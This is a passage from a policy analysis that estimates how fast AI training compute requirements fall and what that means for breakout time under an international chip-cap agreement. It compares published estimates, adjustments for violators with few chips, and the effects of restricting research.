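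The most direct method is to train old and new recipes side by side. Patel and Han did this with public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, combining designs from one year with data from another. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the models had learned from different text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per run, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient.

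The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, the slowest estimate here. Patel and Han knew exactly how much compute each run used, but their experiment covers only public methods and pretraining, and its runs were about 100,000 times smaller than the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft. They point out that small models benefit more from carefully chosen data, and that many new designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible.

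Retraining experiments also suggest that progress has been less steady than a halving time implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. A new rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounts for most of the rest. These gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones, so the rate depends on the scale at which researchers measure it.

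### What OpenAI's loss data show

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Outsiders rarely get this kind of evidence. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, including possible limits on how far they go. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while later models have gone below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

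In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it, with the date of the break between them estimated from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

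It would be a mistake to conclude that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. Loss falls when a developer finds better methods, but it also falls when the developer trains a larger model on more data. A simple version of the scaling law makes the problem clear:

L = E + a × (q × F)^(−γ).

Here F is training compute, q is the efficiency of the algorithms, and a and γ are constants. The loss depends only on q multiplied by F, so different combinations of the two can give the same loss. Suppose a new model's loss is as low as the old methods would have reached with 30 times the compute. The developer may have made the algorithms 30 times as efficient, used 30 times the compute with the old algorithms, or made the algorithms 5 times as efficient and used 6 times the compute.

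Even the product of q and F, the effective compute, is hard to work out from the published numbers. If γ is 0.1 and E is zero, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the effective compute. If E is 0.5, the same fall takes about 95 times the effective compute, because it is a larger share of the loss that can be removed. These values are illustrative, but they show why a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not correspond to a fixed increase in compute.

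Outsiders could separate the two causes if OpenAI published how much compute it used for each of the 13 models, along with the losses of a few smaller models trained with each generation's recipe. They could use the smaller models to plot loss against compute for the old recipe, then estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to reach the new model's loss. If it would have needed 60 times the compute of the earlier run, and the new run used 10 times as much, the algorithms became six times as efficient. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also asks AI companies to publish data on algorithmic progress, because the measured rate depends on how and at what scale they measure it. Outside estimates of compute are a poor substitute, since Anthropic says that estimates for its own models have typically been too high.

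*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the break. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When OpenAI solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and also use chips that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model of that period as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

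If gw is right, the steep line since February mostly reflects improvements that researchers found in earlier years but that hadn't reached a released model. The flat line before it would then understate progress, and the steep line shouldn't be projected forward. Either way, the series covers only one company and less than a year after the break, so it is a reason to expect faster progress than the older studies found but isn't enough to estimate a new halving time.

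The measurement may also be off. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it divides text when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for the change, models from GPT-4o onwards would look worse than they are, which would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this possibility, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from the measurement, because the test text is code and developers have recently trained their models on more code.

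Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open reasoning models on web pages, code and other text, and found that the three losses correlated strongly. That makes it less likely that code is a special case, although OpenAI's private models might differ.

### Progress that loss doesn't show

Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) shares the loss curve of Anthropic's own models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's series, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, though GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and was far more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and reasoning,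 apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

OpenAI's o3 is another example. It had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o a score of 127. These appear to be points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks by the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to Epoch AI, the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate.

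Ivanov tried to measure this hidden progress more systematically by fitting an equation to the 19 open models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts each model's capability from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. By this measure, about half of the progress (between 35 and 75 percent) didn't show up in loss.

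Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the closed models of leading developers. The result does suggest that the 2024 baseline, which relies on loss, would give too slow a rate even if extended to the present. But it doesn't show how far required compute has fallen, because some of the hidden progress came from developers using more compute for reinforcement learning rather than from better algorithms.

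### Which rate fits a breakout estimate

The rate to use depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids systems more capable than any that exist, a violator has no finished model to copy, so frontier progress is the closer match. The best available figure is sixfold a year, with a wide range. If somebody has already built the forbidden system, as when the agreement requires developers to withdraw a model that was in use, the violator can follow a known path and may have access to the model's outputs. Catch-up progress is then the right measure, and 16-fold a year is a better central figure than 60-fold.

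In the 95-month case, the cap stops giving a year's warning after about nine months at the 16-fold rate, compared with 14 at sixfold.

An agreement might also move from the first situation to the second. If one party secretly reaches the forbidden capability and its methods or outputs leak, the compute everyone else needs to reach it could start falling at the catch-up rate.

These rates also come from a period when developers competed openly and chip supplies grew fast. Nobody has measured algorithmic progress under a chip cap. All the measurements use models from 2025 or earlier, except OpenAI's loss series and Ivanov's study, and neither of those gives a rate for compute. The threefold figure looks too slow as a central estimate for today, since it leaves out later training and nearly every newer measurement that includes later training is higher.

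The table converts each estimate to both units, with the published range in brackets where there is one.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preferred equation | Compute to reach a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, ten best equations pooled | The same, allowing for uncertainty about the equation | 2.9-fold (1.6 to 256) | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) |
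| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | The same | about 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | about 8 months (2 to 22) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Frontier progress on combined benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 4.6 months (2.1 to no halving) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms | Progress among the most efficiently trained models | 9-fold (3 to 40) | 3.8 months (2.3 to 7.6) |
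| MIRI, median | Catch-up progress on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 57-fold | 2.1 months |
| MIRI, weighted average without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | The same | 44-fold | 2.2 months |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast | Expected catch-up progress over the following year | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 2.8 months (1.6 to 12) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Efficiency inferred from the price of using open models | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
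| Amodei | A guess about overall algorithmic progress in 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| Patel and Han | Public data and designs retrained at small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Cotra and Denain | Fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2022–2026 | unknown without training compute | unknown |

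## Adjusting the rate for a group that has few chips

The published rates mostly describe developers who had plenty of chips and bought more every year. A violator under a cap has a small stock that hardly grows, so improvements that work best in large training runs help it less than they helped those developers. Other improvements help it more, especially learning from a model that someone else has trained.

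### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues to particular inventions. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving came from changing where the network applies normalisation, which keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. This reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44.

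Even these modest savings didn't multiply when the changes were combined. Based on the separate tests, reversing four of the changes at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but it rose by a factor of only 1.33. At the same small scale, the whole move from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9.

They then trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. After subtracting the loss that no model can avoid, they found that the Transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 as training compute C rises, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. The difference looks small, but it means that the Transformer's advantage keeps growing. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs less compute by a factor proportional to

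C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28.

Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the saving. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the training compute of notable models in 2023, implies that an early Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

Correcting the balance between data and model size also saves more compute in larger runs. A rule published in 2020 put most extra compute into larger models, but in 2022 researchers found that model size and data should grow equally fast. If developers had followed the old rule, the correction reduced the compute they needed 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted contribute a further 2.6-fold, which brings the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on the size of the run account for 88 percent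 of that total. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total over the same period is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

The study extrapolates its large-scale figures from results below 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI objects that this spans about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, although the two scale-dependent gains would still account for most of it. The study may also understate how much of the gain depends on scale, because it counts a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of text. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains from such models of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, both rising with compute.

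*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two changes to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another, made the smaller model less efficient but left the larger one about as efficient as before. Three other changes together made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient, but the larger one only 1.8 times. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results support the paper's conclusion that restricting chips slows progress without stopping it, because some methods work well in very small training runs.

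Filtering the training data also helps small runs more than large ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with a lot. For a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that filtering stops helping at about 10^30 FLOP, which is a thousand times the run in the 95-month case and far beyond any covert project. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter is looser for larger runs. In one collection, the best share of the text to keep rises from 3 percent in small runs to a predicted 10 percent at 10^23 FLOP.

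### How much of a sixfold gain reaches the violator

Algorithmic gains multiply from year to year, so the share s that reaches the violator applies to the exponent. Required compute falls by a factor of 6^s a year and halves every 4.6/s months. If half the progress reaches the violator, the yearly gain is about 2.4-fold, not threefold. The last column shows when the cap stops giving a year's warning in the 95-month case.

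| Share of the gain | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | End of one-year warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6-fold | 4.6 months | month 14 |
| Three-quarters | 3.8-fold | 6.2 months | month 18 |
| Half | 2.4-fold | 9.3 months | month 28 |
| A quarter | 1.6-fold | 18.6 months | month 55 |

The MIT experiments give a rough idea of the right share. On a logarithmic scale, the total gain at 10^16 FLOP is 37 percent of the gain at 10^22. Forethought used an earlier version of the results to compare runs that grew with the industry, where the halving time was about 7 months, with runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP, where it was about 13 months. The fixed runs therefore got about half the gain, and they were roughly five factors of ten smaller than the largest runs. Both comparisons suggest that the share falls by about ten percentage points for each tenfold reduction in run size.

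The adjustment depends on the FLOP in the training run, and a fairly small number of chips can do a large run given enough time. A reasonable reference point for the sixfold rate is 10^25 FLOP, which the largest models had passed by 2025. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in a month and 1,000 reach it in nine and a half months, so projects of that size should get nearly all the gain. Sixteen H100s can do only 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fiftieth of the reference point. They would keep about 83 percent of the gain on a log scale, which reduces the rate from sixfold to 4.4-fold.

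A better reason to lower the rate for larger projects is that part of the measured progress comes from runs getting bigger. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Because the design stays the same, efficiency doesn't rise from one model to the next, yet it appears to rise by 63 percent a year when the models are measured against LSTMs.

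A violator with a fixed chip stock doesn't get this growth, and already has the Transformer. If a developer had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and trained at the 2023 scale throughout, the other inventions in the study would have cut the compute it needed about tenfold by 2023 (3.7 × 2.6), or 1.5-fold a year. On a log scale, that is about half the study's average of 2.1-fold a year, so half is a defensible low estimate of the share. This estimate leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, though, and the gain from another invention as important as the Transformer could reach a hidden project all at once.

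### Which kinds of progress a violator could use

The share also depends on what the violator can obtain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the post quickly, but the division is useful because an agreement would affect each kind differently.

| Kind of progress | Size, according to Byrnes | Use to a violator |
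|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods, such as network designs and optimisers | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer | Published methods are available; later ones have to leak or be rediscovered |
| Methods for handling long texts | Very important, but hard to measure | Many are public |
| Tuning for particular chips | Possibly 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling | Available, but raises utilisation instead of lowering required compute |
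| Better data, including stronger models' outputs | Important, but hard to measure | Depends on access to data and models |
| New kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning | Doesn't fit a measure of efficiency | Available to a project with a good enough starting model |

Commenters disputed several of these judgements. One said that the MIT study, Byrnes's main source, had tested only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. The commenter listed 15 that the study had left out, and put the gain from one new optimiser, Muon, at about twofold. Gundlach's team replied that their study covers only 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out Muon, reinforcement learning and the methods for long texts. Another objection was that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one trained without it.

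The commenter with the list also argued that tuning has done little for large runs. Utilisation in these runs stayed between 30 and 55 percent from 2019 to 2025, because engineers spent most of their effort offsetting the delays that come with bigger clusters. A violator whose cluster stays the same size might gain more from tuning. But utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so a project that starts at 40 percent can raise it at most 2.5-fold.

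As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, roughly a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, tuning 2.5-fold, core learning methods 5-fold and better data 8-fold. Only learning methods and data reduce the compute required, and these guesses imply a combined reduction of 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

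In their retraining experiments, Patel and Han measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year when they changed data and model designs together, less than the 1.9-fold implied by the gains from changing each separately. These low rates come from very small runs on public data, so they are a better guide to what a hobbyist could do than to what a government with 10,000 chips could do.

An agreement could make the most difference on data. A violator can download filtered web text before anyone suspects it, but private data is harder to get. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data to developers, had over $1 billion in revenue. A secret project would struggle to buy data on that scale without attracting attention.

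A group with few chips can save compute by using a stronger model as a teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on models with up to 12.6 billion parameters. It found that learning from a teacher saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit that depends on the student's size. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does just as well. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student if the gap in capability between them is too large.

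If an agreement stops developers from building stronger models, the teacher models stop improving too. A violator could still save a lot of compute by having its model learn from the best teacher available, but only once. The saving should therefore reduce C0, the compute required at signature, rather than count toward the yearly rate.

Reinforcement learning also needs a good starting model, because training can reward a success only if the model sometimes achieves it. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward. Forethought suspects that it works poorly below a certain scale, though nobody has measured how its benefit grows with compute. A violator that starts from a strong open model would avoid much of this difficulty.

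### Existing models and computation at running time

Continuing to train an open model can save a violator more compute than a year of algorithmic progress. If an open model supplied nine-tenths of the 10^27 FLOP in the 95-month case, the run would take 9.5 months, so the cap would give less than a year's warning even on the day it took effect. At the sixfold rate, algorithmic progress takes 15 months to save as much. The violator may save less compute than went into the open model, because the model's design or training data may not suit the new purpose.

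A violator that has a copy of the forbidden system doesn't need to train one, so its breakout time is only the time needed to install the system. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while only a few chips in a single cluster can run it. Governments may also be unable to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy.

Using more computation when a model runs can also replace some training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* quotes an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models use much more computation per answer. According to Forethought, some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they did in training. A violator could therefore stop training earlier and make up the difference by running the model longer.

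However, a small chip stock limits how much the violator can do this way. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for about one copy of the largest open models, so 10,000 could hold about 625 copies. Each copy can handle several requests at once, but those requests share the same chips. If every task takes ten times as much reasoning, the stock finishes a tenth as many tasks in the same time.

Whether that protects anyone depends on the danger. A few copies might be enough to help design a pathogen, while replacing a large research staff could take thousands. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need a lot of computation to run the model, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

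The limit on copies may loosen over time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. The estimate uses chip sales, so part of the gain may come from newer chips that are especially good at running models. A violator with old chips wouldn't get that part.

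### Reaching a danger level and winning a race

A violator with few chips will usually stay behind a developer with many, but the violator can still be dangerous. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability takes less investment over time, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more capability, so the largest developers move ahead too. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) drew the same distinction for data efficiency.

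Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual who all have the same methods and keep their spending constant. At first none of them can build a system with a certain capability. As efficiency rises, the large developer can build one first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer can do much more, but the individual still has the original capability.

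Breakout to a fixed danger level depends on the access effect. If a system becomes dangerous at a certain capability, what matters is when the violator can afford to train it, and a more capable system elsewhere doesn't change that date. With equal methods, a group with r times fewer chips can do the same run in the same time after a delay of

h × log2(r) months.

A hundredfold disadvantage in chips therefore delays the violator by 31 months at the sixfold rate, or by 53 months if required compute halves every eight months. In both cases, the larger party still has a hundred times as many chips when the violator reaches the larger party's earlier capability.

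The performance effect matters if the agreement breaks down and the parties start to race. If the violator has 10,000 usable chips and the others have a million, the others could repeat the violator's one-year training run in under four days, plus time for preparation and later training. Methods that work better at larger scale would increase their advantage. The prospect of losing such a race might deter a government that wants to overtake its rivals, but would do less to deter one that only needs a particular weapon.

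A lead may not provide a defence either. Pilz and colleagues point out that a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. In some fields, extra capability also stops being useful beyond a certain level, so smaller groups can catch up with the leader.

### A rule for adjusting the rate

A negotiator can adjust the rate for a particular violator as follows:

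1. Start with sixfold a year for a capability that nobody has reached, or 16-fold for one that somebody has.
2. Estimate the compute the violator could use in a year. For each factor of ten below 10^25 FLOP, reduce the exponent by a tenth. For a low estimate at any size, halve the exponent, because a fixed chip stock gets no benefit from growing runs.
3. Reduce the exponent further if there is good evidence that the violator can't get certain methods or data.
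4. Subtract what the violator can save with existing models from C0. Don't subtract savings from distillation if the starting rate is 16-fold, because that rate already includes them.
5. Raise the rate if the violator keeps getting help from models that are themselves improving, or if later training is advancing faster than the sixfold estimate assumes. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, puts the rate at about tenfold when it includes later training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

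The downward adjustments require evidence about a project that is trying to stay hidden. Without that evidence, it is safer to use the full rate. The table applies the rule to several violators that need 10^27 FLOP at signature.

| Violator | Adjusted rate | End of one-year warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips, new capability, access to all methods | 6-fold | month 14 |
| The same, but without half the gains from data | 3.3-fold | month 21 |
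| 16 chips, new capability, access to all methods | 4.4-fold | after 5.7 years |
| 10,000 chips, capability already reached elsewhere | 16-fold | month 9 |
| 10,000 chips, open model supplying nine-tenths of the compute | 6-fold | already over at signature |

The second row assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from data, about the share Patel and Han found in their small runs. Adjusting for scale adds only about a year to the time before the 16-chip cluster becomes a threat. Access to a strong open model matters much more than any of the adjustments for scale, so a negotiator should find out which models the violator already has before refining the rate.

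## Estimating how fast algorithms improve once the agreement is in force

An agreement would change the conditions that produced the sixfold rate. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than they had expected, and governments might forbid some experiments. Progress would probably slow, but nobody knows by how much. That depends partly on whether finding better algorithms requires a large and growing amount of computation.

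### The computation behind past innovations

If good ideas come from small experiments, a chip cap would hardly slow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and calculated the combined speed of the chips.

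Many of the experiments were small. The researchers who invented the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including tests of its separate parts, on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation could repeat all of this in under two hours.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Some of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Testing whether they work at scale may still take a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, was developed with very little computation but on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

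Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either. MIRI's draft allows 16 unmonitored H100s, twice the hardware cap Barnett considered. Its FLOP limits also apply to each training run separately, so a researcher could run any number of small experiments.

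The catalogue probably understates how much compute research takes. It includes only successful ideas, and only the papers that introduced them, although other teams often used much more compute to confirm that an idea worked in larger models. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after pretraining.

On the other hand, researchers under a cap would make better use of their chips. They could run them for longer, stop unpromising experiments sooner and concentrate on ideas that need little compute to test. Barnett points out that this might steer them towards methods especially useful for systems trained with little compute. A covert project would want these methods most.

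Caps may slow algorithmic progress more in future. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the compute used rose 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had more, in which case they could manage with less.

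### A model in which experiments drive progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are the bottleneck to progress. They forecast time horizons, a measure developed by METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute OpenAI used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

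Their model of algorithmic progress is a standard one from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of E. When growth in compute halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency halves too. Training compute also grows half as fast, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

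Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. On the old trend, an AI system would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability by 2029. The slowdown would delay that to 2033, and would delay 80 percent reliability by seven years.

A chip cap could stop the growth in compute altogether. In the long run, the equation then gives no growth in algorithmic efficiency either, but progress would fade gradually. If E stays constant, the solution is

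A(t) / A(0) = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β),

where t is in years and g is the rate of progress at signature. For a sixfold yearly fall, g is the natural logarithm of 6, or 1.79. With β equal to 1, required compute falls 2.8-fold in the first year and 4.6-fold over two years, compared with 36-fold over two years at a constant sixfold rate. With β equal to 0.5, it falls 3.6-fold and then 7.8-fold.

In the 95-month case, the cap would stop giving a year's warning after 46 months if β is 1 and after 24 months if β is 0.5, instead of after 14 months. With these values of β, which are only illustrative, freezing research compute could delay that point by 10 to 32 months.

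An agreement that also took chips away from researchers would slow their progress immediately. If λ is 0.5, cutting experimental compute tenfold reduces the rate of progress by a factor of about 3.2, so a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability would become a fall of about 1.8-fold.

The model's evidence is weakest for the link that matters most here, between experiments and better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose almost linearly with training compute, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments lead to better algorithms, which the model assumes. The number of researchers grew steadily along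 with compute and capability, so the same data would also fit if researchers mattered more than chips.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the equation. Progress then depends on growth in both compute and the research workforce, and the original result holds if both slow down together. A cap on chips might not slow workforce growth, because laboratories could keep hiring. AI-assisted research may also raise the rate of progress, but the main model leaves this out because it treats compute as the only bottleneck.

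### What would reconcile the two results

The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. If a cap prevents half of all innovations, and these would have been worth as much on average as the rest, progress halves on a logarithmic scale. A sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed then becomes about 2.4-fold. The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives the same result if compute grows half as fast. Barnett doesn't consider the loss of half the innovations dramatic, but it would double the halving time to about 9 months and make the cap last twice as long.

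The results still differ over a complete freeze, partly because they are about different quantities. Barnett asks what one group could discover under a cap, while Whitfill and colleagues use the total compute for experiments. If ten thousand groups each had eight H100s, no group could do a large experiment, but together they would have 80,000 chips. An agreement that lets small groups keep their chips may therefore slow research less than one that reduces the total number of chips.

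Failed experiments also use compute. If researchers test a hundred ideas for every one that works, total compute could limit progress even though each successful experiment needs little. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they use, including on failures, and measuring how much each innovation saves. The catalogue gives every innovation equal weight, although the Transformer took little compute to discover and saved far more compute than most of the others.

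Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much compute they used for all their experiments and how much compute each resulting method saved at several scales. Evidence from a group that kept its researchers but stopped getting more chips would be even more useful.

The slowdown could also be smaller for a violator than for the field as a whole. A chip cap would most hold back methods that pay off only in very large training runs, because researchers need big experiments to find them. Those methods are also the least useful to a small covert project. Half the usual rate is a reasonable estimate under a tight cap on research compute, but a violator's algorithms could improve faster than that.

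### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft doesn't rely on the chip cap to slow research. Scher and colleagues argue that if algorithms kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. They also worry that approaches to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This covers:

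- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across many sites outside monitored facilities
- better manufacturing processes for AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't raise general capability. An international body would decide which restricted projects may continue under monitoring and which are banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. In training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only approved methods.

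Scher and colleagues don't estimate how much this would slow progress. They have some reason to expect a large effect, because few people do this work. They put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, and the group critical to the most advanced models probably numbers in the hundreds. Most researchers also want legal, paid work, so cutting off funding and publication could stop many projects without prosecutions. The United States has controlled nuclear research in a similar way since 1946, when Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it.

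However, the effect of a ban depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce it. Tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Barnett's catalogue suggests that such people could still make useful discoveries on a handful of chips. General methods will also be hard to separate from applications. For example, a better optimiser developed for a protein model might work just as well for language models.

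Even under a perfectly enforced ban on open research, a covert project could still do its own research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project imagines a hidden project with 100,000 chips in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, after a decade of work, the hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient. That is a yearly gain of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold, and at those rates the cap in the 95-month case would last between four and a half and nine years. This is a thought experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that progress would stop.

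### Publishing all research and adding chips

The AI Futures Project recommends a different policy in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI continues to improve during most of this time, but regulators try to get the improvement from adding monitored chips instead of from new algorithms. Companies must publish their algorithms and code, while the trained models and some of the data stay secret.

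The planners prefer this partly because algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, 400 times fewer than the roughly 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029, about half of which are used for AI research. If the project uses the same methods as everyone else, required compute must halve 8.6 times before it can match what the whole world's chips could already do. That takes 40 months if required compute falls sixfold a year and 80 months if it falls 2.4-fold. An advantage in chips lasts longer when algorithmic progress is slower.

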